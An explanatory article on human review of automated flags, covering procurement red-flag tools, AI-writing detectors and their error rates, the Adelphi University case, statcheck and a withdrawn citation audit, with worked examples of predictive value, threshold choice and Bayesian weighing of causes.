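# Human oversight of automated flagging systems: finding the cause of a flag and avoiding over-reliance

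## What does a flag say, and what is left for a person to judge?

Automated flagging systems search large numbers of cases for signs of a problem and mark, or flag, the ones a person should look at. Governments use them on public contracts, universities on student essays, security staff on bags and visitors, and AI companies on the actions of their own software agents. Some systems flag a case when it meets a fixed rule, and others when a computed score passes a set threshold. In both, a flag means that the case matches a pattern, but it seldom comes with the reason for the match.

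The reviewer is the person who examines the output, before or after anyone acts on it. Law and policy usually call this work human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect let the machine decide. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". To avoid it, reviewers need to know what the output settles and what it leaves open, which a single public contract can illustrate.

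### From the tender record to the screen

Suppose a ministry of education advertises a contract that any firm can bid on, and only one does. This example comes from the manual for Cardinal, free software that looks for warning signs of corruption and collusion in public purchasing. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on open data about government contracts, makes the software. Its *Cardinal, an open-source library to calculate public procurement red flags* (2024) mentions work with partners in Ecuador and the Dominican Republic. More than 50 governments publish data in the format that Cardinal reads.

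Officials enter the tender in an electronic system, which exports a record. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Single bid received (R018)*, the flag depends on only two fields in that record, the number of firms that submitted a bid and the type of procedure. Cardinal flags the tender if the number is 1 and the procedure is "open" or "selective", the two types that it treats as competitive. The manual's sample record consists of an identifier, the number 1 and the word "open". For this record, Cardinal returns the identifier with the code R018 and the value 1.0.

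That value is always 1.0, both for a school in a valley with one builder and for a ministry whose officials warned off every rival of a favoured firm. According to the manual, the rule exists because a lack of competition might mean that competition was suppressed, which would suit a corrupt buyer with a winner already in mind. This is a reason to look at single-bid tenders in general, but it applies equally to all of them, so it cannot help a reviewer tell one from another.

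Cardinal's rule has a built-in threshold, since only a single bidder triggers it. Other tools compute a graded score, and somebody has to choose the threshold. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a Korean system that turns bid prices, the number of participants and the procurement method into a score for possible bid-rigging. A score above the threshold signals a need to collect more information about the tender. A lower threshold would catch more rigged tenders but also flag more honest ones.

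The score a reviewer sees can be several calculations removed from the fact that raised it. Until mid-2026, many authorities that spend EU money used Arachne, the European Commission's risk-scoring tool. *Arachne* (Smets, 2024), a training deck for those authorities, describes its 107 indicators in seven categories; one of the procurement indicators compares the number of valid tenders with the number received. Each indicator has a maximum weight. A category's score, which cannot exceed 50, is the average of its three, five or ten highest risks, and the project's overall score is the average of the categories, 39 in the deck's example. Colours show the level of risk, from none to very high. To find the tender that raised the overall score, a reviewer has to work back through both rounds of averaging. Users can do this by opening the details behind each score and following its history, according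 to the European Commission's *ARACHNE Difference between V1.2.4 and V2.0*. The successor, Arachne+, took over between April and June 2026 with 78 indicators. The European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* states that it, too, makes no automatic decisions.

The absence of a flag needs to be interpreted as carefully as a flag. The Open Contracting Partnership's *indicators* page explains that a missing code in Cardinal's results can mean either that the tender raised no flag or that the software could not calculate the indicator. Arachne avoided this ambiguity by using a separate colour for missing data. Sometimes the data an indicator needs is not public. *Exploring Root Causes of a Lack of Competition in Federal Procurement* (2026), from Canada's Office of the Procurement Ombud, notes that the government's main tender portal does not show how many bids a closed tender received, so an outsider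 could not apply the single-bid rule to the portal's data.

### Four judgments

The reviewer looking at the ministry's contract still has to judge whether the flag is correct, what caused it, how serious the matter is, and what to do. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Checking whether a flag is correct means comparing the rule's conditions with the documents, for example to confirm that exactly one firm bid and that the procedure was open. A clerk may have typed 1 for 11, or entered a direct award as an open tender. Missing data can also make a flag wrong. The Public Procurement Data Space, an EU portal for contract data, publishes measures of its own missing fields. Some of Arachne's indicators compared a project with the average of its peers, and Molemans (2016) warned in *Arachne FAQ* that incomplete data could make those averages imprecise and so produce false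 positives.

A flag can result from misconduct, an honest mistake, a legitimate exception, bad data or a fault in the tool. If a tool flags a tender for having few bids and the count is right, the explanation lies mostly outside the record. The OECD's list of possible causes includes small pools of suppliers, restrictive tender design, geography and poor outreach, as well as favouritism and fraud. To choose among these causes, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as whether the specification fits only one product or how many firms bid when a neighbouring ministry bought the same thing.

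A person must separately judge how serious a flagged problem is. A careless specification for a large hospital may waste more public money than a bribe over a few classroom chairs, though only the bribe is a crime. Cardinal's score is always 1.0, so it can't be used to compare how serious cases are. Arachne's score of 39 is an average of weighted warning signs, not a probability of fraud or an estimate of the loss.

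According to the Office of the Procurement Ombud, a buyer who receives only one bid can accept it if it meets the technical requirements, check first that the price is reasonable, or cancel and start again, which takes time and money and may bring no better result. The buyer can do any of these without assuming wrongdoing. Smets tells Arachne's users to verify the risk first, and says they need to pursue only the red flags that their anti-fraud strategy covers. According to Molemans, a "follower" in the software could add information to a case and propose a change in its status, and a "supervisor" accepted or declined the proposal.

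### How a correct detection leads to a wrong accusation

The Canadian figures show how much the first two judgments can differ. In reviews of 17 large federal departments between 2018 and 2023, the Office of the Procurement Ombud found a single bid in 53 of 180 open competitions and in 106 of 303 limited ones. A tool that counted bids would have flagged all 159, and its count would have been right each time. The office discusses possible causes, including needlessly strict criteria, selection methods that reward past contracts over good proposals, rules so complex that only regular suppliers can follow them, and collusion. Only collusion is an offence by the bidders. The other causes point to the buyer or the system, and strict criteria can result from clumsy drafting or be a way to favour someone. The office lacked the data to say how common each cause was.

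An accusation names a person and an act, and usually an intention. The record behind a single-bid flag contains none of these, so a reviewer who moves straight from "one bid" to "this firm rigged the tender" has added them without evidence. The mistake is easy to miss because the number of bids, which anyone can check, is correct. Where single bids are common, the same reasoning would produce many unsupported accusations. The Dominican Republic's procurement agency monitors all tenders with 21 red flags, and the Open Contracting Partnership (2024) reports that 60% of tenders there drew one bid in 2023.

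The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)58* (2025) likewise states that the Arachne tool does not assess the conduct of individual recipients and that its alerts are not proof of error, irregularity or fraud.

In the British Post Office scandal, the error came earlier, in the detection itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches, for embezzlement. A sound check of the accounts could have exposed the error. But recounting the bids won't protect an honest firm that happened to be the only bidder, because the count is already correct.

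### Names for the errors

Whether a flag counts as an error depends on what the tool is meant to find. If R018 is meant to find single bids, it is wrong only when the data are wrong, but if it is meant to find rigging, every innocent single bid it flags is a false positive. The examples below assume the goal is to find rigging, and their numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
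| False positive | A flag on a case that does not have the problem the tool looks for | The tool flags an honest tender in a region with one qualified builder. |
| False positive rate | The share of problem-free cases that the tool flags | The tool flags 90 of 900 honest tenders, a rate of 10%. |
| Sensitivity | The share of real problems that the tool flags | The tool flags 60 of 100 rigged tenders, a sensitivity of 60%. |
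| Automation bias | The tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants | A reviewer reads a market survey that explains the single bid, and still suspects fraud because the screen is red. |
| Commission error | Acting on an automated output that is wrong | An official cancels an honest contract because of the flag. |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the tool did not flag it | Two colluding firms both bid, no flag appears, and the official signs without opening the file. |
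| Over-reliance | Accepting a tool's output when it is wrong | A reviewer confirms a flag that rests on a typing error. |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting a tool's output when it is right | A reviewer who has seen many innocent single bids waves through a rigged one. |

The two rates describe the tool. Neither gives the chance that a particular flagged tender is rigged, because that also depends on how common rigging is. The last five terms describe people. Automation bias is a tendency, while over-reliance and errors of commission and omission happen on particular occasions, whether or not automation bias is the cause.

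### Where the ideas come from

Most of this vocabulary grew out of research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily turning an automated aid on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. An agency that buys a flagging tool and then dismisses the staff who could check its flags would be an example. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms. They argued that these often arise because designers balance false alarms against missed problems without considering the base rate, which is the share of all screened cases that have the problem.

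Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated decision aids in a NASA research programme in the 1990s, identified two characteristic errors of automation bias. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes omission errors as failures to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. People make commission errors when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A 1998 paper by Mosier and colleagues attributed these errors to a mental shortcut in which people use the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

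Other researchers attribute the bias to excessive trust in the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses both explanations to separate a weak form, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and defer to the machine anyway. On either explanation, contrary evidence must have been available, so if a reviewer follows a wrong flag without access to the bid file, the error is not evidence of bias. This matters for blame, because the remedy is to give the reviewer access to the file, and telling them to be more vigilant would not help.

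In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a device but not have time to engage it. They argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds this level overtrust and trust that falls below it distrust. One example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. An example of distrust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

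Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little, so counting the errors they accept measures only half of how well they review. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, equate misuse with over-reliance and disuse with under-reliance, and conclude that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A test that counted only caught errors would give full marks to a reviewer who rejected everything. Lee and See add that a person can trust one function of a system and not another. A reviewer might reasonably trust Cardinal to count the bids in a complete record, but not trust it at all to explain why there was only one.

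## How likely is a flagged case to be a real problem?

To judge how far to trust a tool, a reviewer needs to know how often its flags are right. This is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the problem. It depends on the tool's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the base rate of the problem. AI-writing detectors, which estimate whether a language model such as ChatGPT produced a text, are a useful example because teachers act on their flags and researchers have tested them many times.

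### Working out the share of correct flags

As a share of all screened cases, correct flags equal the sensitivity times the base rate. False positives equal the false positive rate times the share of cases without the problem. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

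Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays with a hypothetical detector that has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. If AI wrote 10% of the essays (the base rate), the detector flags 900 of those 1,000. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote themselves, so 900 of its 990 flags are correct. The other two rows of the table use a lower base rate, and the last also uses a higher false positive rate.

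| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | about 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | about 48% |
| 1% | 4% | 90 | 396 | about 19% |

The first two rows use the same detector, but at the lower base rate only about half of the flagged cases are real problems.

Teachers rarely know the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are real problems, but they can do a rough check using the share that a tool flags. False positives cannot exceed the false positive rate times the number of cases screened. If a tool with a 1% false positive rate flags 3% of a class, up to a third of its flags may be wrong.

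By the same check, a flag is much more likely to be correct where AI use is common. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each containing five essays. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants, and nearly all of those flags must have been wrong. In 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants. If the false positive rate had stayed at 1.4% or below, at most one in 40 flagged applicants was a false positive.

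Turnitin sells plagiarism and AI detection software to schools. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the software attributed at least 20% of the text to AI in just under a tenth of submissions. *Using Turnitin's AI Detection with Care*, a guide for faculty, gives the company's stated false positive rate as 1 in 100 human-written documents. If that rate applied at the 20% threshold, roughly one flag in ten could have been wrong.

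### Choosing a threshold

A strict threshold keeps false positives down but can miss a lot of AI use, as the admissions data show. When Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, it flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from before ChatGPT and 29% of those from 2025. When they also counted "mixed" essays and lower-confidence results, it flagged 1.0% to 1.6% of the older essays and 54% of the 2025 essays. False positives can explain only a small part of that 25-point increase, so the strict setting missed a good deal of the AI use that the programme banned, which included partial use.

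Error rates per essay also understate the risk to a person who submits several. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays at its looser setting, but 11.9% of that year's applicants had at least one flagged essay. A few of these flags may have been right, since ChatGPT came out a day before the deadline.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, and adjust each detector's threshold to stay under it. This lets them compare tools whose scores use different scales. It also requires them to decide who should bear the errors. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, point out that a false positive burdens an author, who must contest it, while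 a missed case burdens the reviewers and editors who take the text for the author's own. They report that one computer science conference screened a whole track with a commercial detector in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track, without review. A strict cap makes sense where a flag can lead to rejection without review, but a teacher who uses flags only to decide whom to talk to can accept a looser one.

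### Why a second flag may add little

A teacher may try to confirm a flag by running the essay through a second detector. In the second row of the table, the first detector flagged 90 AI-written essays and 99 human ones. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks all 189. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it flags 81 of the AI-written essays and one of the human ones, so about 99% of the essays that both detectors flag are AI-written. If it repeats half of the first detector's false flags, it flags about 50 of the human essays, and only 62% of the essays that both flag are AI-written.

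Similar tools tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors of the same design, each on abstracts rewritten by a different language model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. If their errors had been independent, at least one detector would have flagged about 21% of human abstracts. The actual figure was 11.9%, because the detectors often flagged the same ones. That is still far above 1%, so trying one detector after another until one flags a text greatly increases the risk of a false accusation.

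Commercial detectors share weak spots too. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them and found that all three missed AI text most often in scientific writing. But detectors can still disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports running GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram had labelled the article AI.

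In *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?*, a post on Pangram's website, Spero (2025) suggests escalating the matter if a student's work is flagged repeatedly, because the odds of multiple mistakes are "miniscule". This assumes the mistakes are independent, but a student's essays tend to share a style, so one false flag can make another more likely. The admissions data suggest the effect is modest. Pangram's looser setting falsely flagged 1.6% of essays in 2021. If those errors had been random, about 7.7% of applicants would have had at least one false flag. The actual share was 7.2%, so the errors were slightly concentrated on the same people. Several flags are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

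### Common misreadings of a score

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that reading a detector's score as its degree of certainty can mislead. People often go further and take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance that the student cheated. Scales also differ between tools and between kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas found that the Pangram threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A score of 0.5 would therefore be well above the threshold for reviews and well below the one for novels.

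Even when a detector is right that AI was used on a text, the student may not have broken any rules. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model polish the prose of published abstracts and told it to make at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on the abstracts' age. Some universities allow this kind of help and others forbid it, and a reviewer cannot tell from the score how a student used AI.

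Reviewers can also misread Turnitin's percentage as a measure of certainty. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines it as the amount of qualifying text that a language model likely produced, so a score of 100% means that the software marked all of that text, not that the result is certain. According to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*, only long-form prose counts, so the percentage may not describe the whole submission. The company found more false positives at low percentages, and Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* explains that scores from 1% to 19% appear only as an asterisk.

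A 1% false positive rate means that the software wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays. The share of flags that are wrong can be much higher, and in the second row of the table it is more than half despite the 1% rate. Some false positive rates apply to sentences instead of essays. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin acknowledged a false positive rate of 4% for sentences in 2023. At that rate, the software would wrongly mark an average of two sentences in a 50-sentence human essay. The 4% rate does not give the chance that the software flags the whole essay, so it can't be used in a calculation about essays.

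### What detectors achieve in independent tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that the leading commercial detectors rarely flag text that people wrote without help. Their success at catching AI text varies much more. In the table, the figures from Jabarian and Imas use a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover different language models.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
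|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% of 1,992 | 1–3% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0.7% of 1,992 | 0.3–3% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0.1% of 1,992 | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% with a plain prompt, 10% when AI imitated an author |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% with a plain prompt, 11% when AI imitated an author |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | under 1% with a plain prompt, 18% when AI imitated an author |
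| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% |

Spero puts Pangram's false positive rate at 1 in 10,000, based on the company's own tests on tens of millions of documents, and says Turnitin advertises about 1 in 200. The independent results are consistent with Pangram's claim, but the samples are too small to confirm it. One false positive in 5,000 texts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.11%, or about 1 in 900, and none in 495 is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.6%. Even at a false positive rate of 0.11%, about 89% of flags would be correct if sensitivity were 90% and the base rate 1%, compared with 48% in the example above. None of the three tests covered Turnitin.

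A detector's sensitivity can drop suddenly when a new language model appears. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5, but 79.8% of those rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno also saw a sudden drop in a detector they had trained only on Meta's earlier models. It caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, whereas detectors trained the same way had caught more than 99% just before that release. A published accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on the models students use now.

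Students can also run AI text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to avoid detection. The evidence on how well humanizers work is mixed. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood one called StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed around half or more of the altered texts in most categories. When Karr and colleagues used another, Undetectable AI, both detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites. If every AI user in the first row of the earlier table used a humanizer, and the detector caught 4% of them, it would flag 40 AI-written essays and 90 human ones. Most flags would fall on students who had written their own work, even at a base rate of 10%.

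### Non-native writers

Concern that detectors wrongly flag non-native writers goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven misjudged had low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording.

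That result does not hold for every current tool. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, but it was evaluating its own product. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found the reverse of the English pattern in Czech, where essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

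Free tools can still be very unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native authors had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After professional editors revised the manuscripts, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, so style alone can change the result in either direction. The study had no native-speaking comparison group, so it cannot show whether these tools wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native speakers. Evidence that autistic writers face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged is so far only anecdotal.

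### A score of 100% at Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay. Newby has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped with the essay. The professor gave it a zero and filed a misconduct report. The report cited a Turnitin score of 100% and concluded that the essay had "been produced by artificial intelligence", according to the judge who later heard the case (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). Newsday reported that the essay also seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

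The professor had treated the amount of marked text as proof of who wrote it. According to the report, Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but denied that AI had fabricated the essay. In court papers, Newby denied using Grammarly to write it. If Grammarly only polished the prose, the essay might contain traces of AI and still be Newby's own.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and Newby told the university that these showed "a 0% chance" of AI authorship. Like the professor, he was treating detector scores as proof, but detectors also miss AI text. Still, the results conflicted with Turnitin's, which was a reason to look for other evidence, such as drafts or the tutor's account. Adelphi instead upheld the finding and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. According to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation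 and wins*, the family hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion.

On 28 January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. Marber criticised the university for ignoring the two other detector results and failing to follow its own procedures, and cited an email in which the professor encouraged Newby to contest the university's finding. The ruling did not decide whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not.

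## What can cause a flag, and how is the cause found?

In the Adelphi case, the professor treated a Turnitin score as if it showed how the essay was written. No score can show that, so a reviewer has to look for other evidence to find the cause of a flag. Automated checks of scientific papers illustrate how to do this, because the papers are public and anyone can repeat many of the calculations.

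### How statcheck recomputes a p-value

Statcheck is a free program that looks for inconsistent statistics, mainly in psychology papers. These papers often report a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" if its p-value is below .05.

A typical result reads "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04". The test statistic, 2.14, measures how far the data differ from what one would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom, 28, depend on the sample size. For a standard test, these two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it without the data.

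The program *statcheck* converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020). It flags a mismatch as an "inconsistency", or as a "gross inconsistency" if the two values fall on opposite sides of .05. It allows for rounding, and it accepts a p-value from a one-sided test if the article contains a word such as "one-tailed". *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found at least one inconsistency in about half of the articles with readable results, and a gross one in about 13%.

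Statcheck often cannot read statistics in tables or in other formats. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings and found that it skipped a result if a semicolon replaced a comma or if an effect size appeared between the test statistic and the p-value. It also misread R², a measure of how well a model fits, as a chi-squared test. As with Cardinal's missing codes, a paper may have no flags because the software could not read it.

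Statcheck also flags p-values that have been corrected for multiple tests. Researchers who run many tests will find some "significant" results by chance, and a common remedy is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected value no longer matches its test statistic, which triggers the flag. Statcheck does not flag a paper for wrongly omitting the correction.

### Six possible causes

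The last cause in the table is the reference standard, the answer key that a tool or tester uses to decide what is correct.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misconduct | An author changes p = .059 to p = .049. | The original output shows .059, and drafts or messages show that the author changed it knowingly. |
| Honest mistake | An author types .002 for .004. | The original output shows .004, and the paper's other slips go in both directions. |
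| Legitimate exception | An author reports a corrected p-value. | The methods section describes the correction, and applying it gives the reported number. |
| Wrong or outdated input data | Conversion from PDF drops a symbol, or the tool reads a superseded version. | The text that the tool read differs from the current published page. |
| Faulty rule or model | The tool treats R² as chi-squared. | The tool also flags correct test cases that have the same form. |
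| Wrong reference standard | A tool calls a citation fake because a database lacks the work. | The work appears on its publisher's website. |

Misconduct and honest mistakes can produce the same wrong number in a paper. To tell them apart, a reviewer usually needs material from outside the paper, such as the output of the statistical software.

The reference standard used to test a tool can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a comparison in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors in both. If the testers had used the human audit as the reference standard, they would have marked some of the agent's correct answers as wrong.

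One report can contain flags with several causes. In 2016, statcheck read 86 of the 98 test results in a paper co-written by Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist, and flagged 18. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) found that four were real slips: a wrong p-value, a wrong test statistic and two wrong degrees of freedom. The other 14 were false positives. Most arose because the paper followed the custom of reporting corrected p-values with the original degrees of freedom, and one arose because statcheck misread a chi-squared test.

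The direction of each mismatch helped to separate these causes. The correction raises p-values, so it could not explain the four reported values that were lower than statcheck's, and those four were real errors. One of the two flags for a possible change in significance was for a reported p-value of .053, which statcheck recalculated as .038. The authors' cautious correction had made the result non-significant and so triggered one of the report's most serious warnings.

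### Finding the cause, step by step

A citation audit by the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter provides an example of a full diagnosis. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. İlter attributed most of these "phantoms" to language models that retrieve correct titles but invent the identifiers that should lead to the works. A reader's question prompted İlter to re-examine the audit and, in November, to withdraw the finding in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The steps below use this case as an example but apply to flags in general.

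1. **Reproduce the flag.** Run the same version of the tool on the same file. If the flag does not return, a change in the software or its settings may explain it. İlter's records labelled some citations a "confirmed hallucination", but the archived code could not reproduce the label, because a different version had produced it.

2. **Check the input.** Compare what the tool read with the original document. The first audit had extracted text from PDFs, which often removed the spaces between words. It had recovered no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files.

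3. **Check the rule.** Work out which condition triggered the flag, and try it on cases with known answers. İlter's rule for finding DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, also captured any text stuck to the end of them. Of 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had such text attached and 33 had identifiers that were cut short.

4. **List rival causes.** Do this before looking for more evidence, so that the first explanation to come to mind isn't the only one to get a test. A citation that a search cannot find might be an invention, a typing error, a damaged entry or a real work that the databases omit.

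5. **Seek evidence that separates them.** Look for something that one cause predicts and another does not. İlter compared authors as well as titles and reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand, with help from an AI assistant. This uncovered 19 real works that were missing from the databases.

6. **Record what remains unknown.** Keep "not found" separate from "not checked", and leave a cause open if the evidence does not settle it. İlter listed four references as unresolved and calculated how much they could change the result.

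None of the 939 original "phantoms" was a fabricated reference. İlter matched 731 of them to entries in the source files and automatically confirmed 652 of those as the cited works. The remaining 208 phantoms matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. The second audit did find 13 fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%), all of which the first audit had missed. Most of these fabrications combined parts of real publications, and two carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted.

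İlter did not determine the cause of those 13. A language model could have produced them, but so could a faulty reference manager or an author working from memory. The same invented co-authors appeared on more than one entry, which makes unrelated human mistakes less plausible but does not prove that AI was responsible. Nobody independently checked İlter's verdicts.

A simple calculation can sometimes test another possible cause of a flag. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article in which statcheck flagged all 15 chi-squared tests. One result was reported with 120 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 9.8 and a p-value of .002, but statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. The study's authors suspected that the degrees of freedom were wrong or that there was some other error, and excluded the article as an outlier. With one degree of freedom, a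 statistic of 9.8 does give a p-value of .002. The article may therefore give the sample size in place of the degrees of freedom, though only the original output could confirm this.

### The PubPeer reports of 2016

In late August 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, began posting statcheck's results on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, often anonymously. According to Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies*, the project covered just under 700,000 results in more than 50,000 papers. Nobody went through steps like the six above before the reports appeared.

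The German Psychological Society objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that authors had no chance to check or answer a report before it became public, and that false positives were hard to remove. Schmidt added that PubPeer was known for exposing forged data, so authors were unsure whether a report was a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct. Some readers took the reports as accusations. The full title of a Boing Boing forum thread, *Statcheck*, described the program as "a data-fakery algorithm", and a researcher there complained that a flagged paper now counted as one of "50,000 retractions".

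In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Hartgerink (2016) wrote that authors received an email and could comment on the reports. He acknowledged that statcheck had misidentified one type of statistic in 151 of 50,845 papers, and promised new reports to correct this. He also cited authors whom statcheck had helped to find real mistakes in their own paper, one of whom called the report a "great service". But in May 2017, Schmidt wrote that demonstrably false entries were still uncorrected.

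The two sides also seemed to disagree about the tool's accuracy. Nuijten and Polanin put its sensitivity between 85.3% and 100% and its specificity, the share of correct results it does not flag, between 96% and 100%. Schmidt reanalysed the developers' data on 1,120 tests and calculated that only 60.4% of flags were correct and that sensitivity was 51.8%.

These figures are largely compatible. Statcheck raised 29 correct flags and 19 false ones. The false flags came from more than 1,000 consistent tests, a false positive rate of under 2%, but they make up 40% of all flags because only about 5% of the tests were truly inconsistent. Schmidt also estimated that statcheck missed 27 errors. Statcheck had not read 435 of the tests, and if 5% of those were inconsistent, they would account for about 22 of the misses. Sensitivity among the tests it did read would then be about 85%, the bottom of the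 developers' range.

Since 2017, the psychology publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on accepted articles before publication and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies. The authors can then check a flag against their own output before anyone else sees it.

### Weighing the causes with Bayes' rule

A reviewer who cannot settle the cause can still estimate how likely each one is. Bayes' rule does this by combining how common each cause is with how well it predicts the evidence:

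Probability of a cause given the evidence = (starting probability of the cause × probability of the evidence under that cause) ÷ the sum of these products for all causes

Suppose statcheck flags two p-values in a paper, both errors favour the paper's hypothesis, and both flags have the same cause. A typing error or a misreading by the tool is equally likely to favour or hurt the hypothesis, so the chance that both errors favour it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the author manipulated the numbers, the assumed chance is 0.9.

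| Cause | Starting probability | Probability that both errors favour the hypothesis | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 70% | 0.25 | 0.175 | 62% |
| Tool misreading | 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 22% |
| Manipulation | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 16% |

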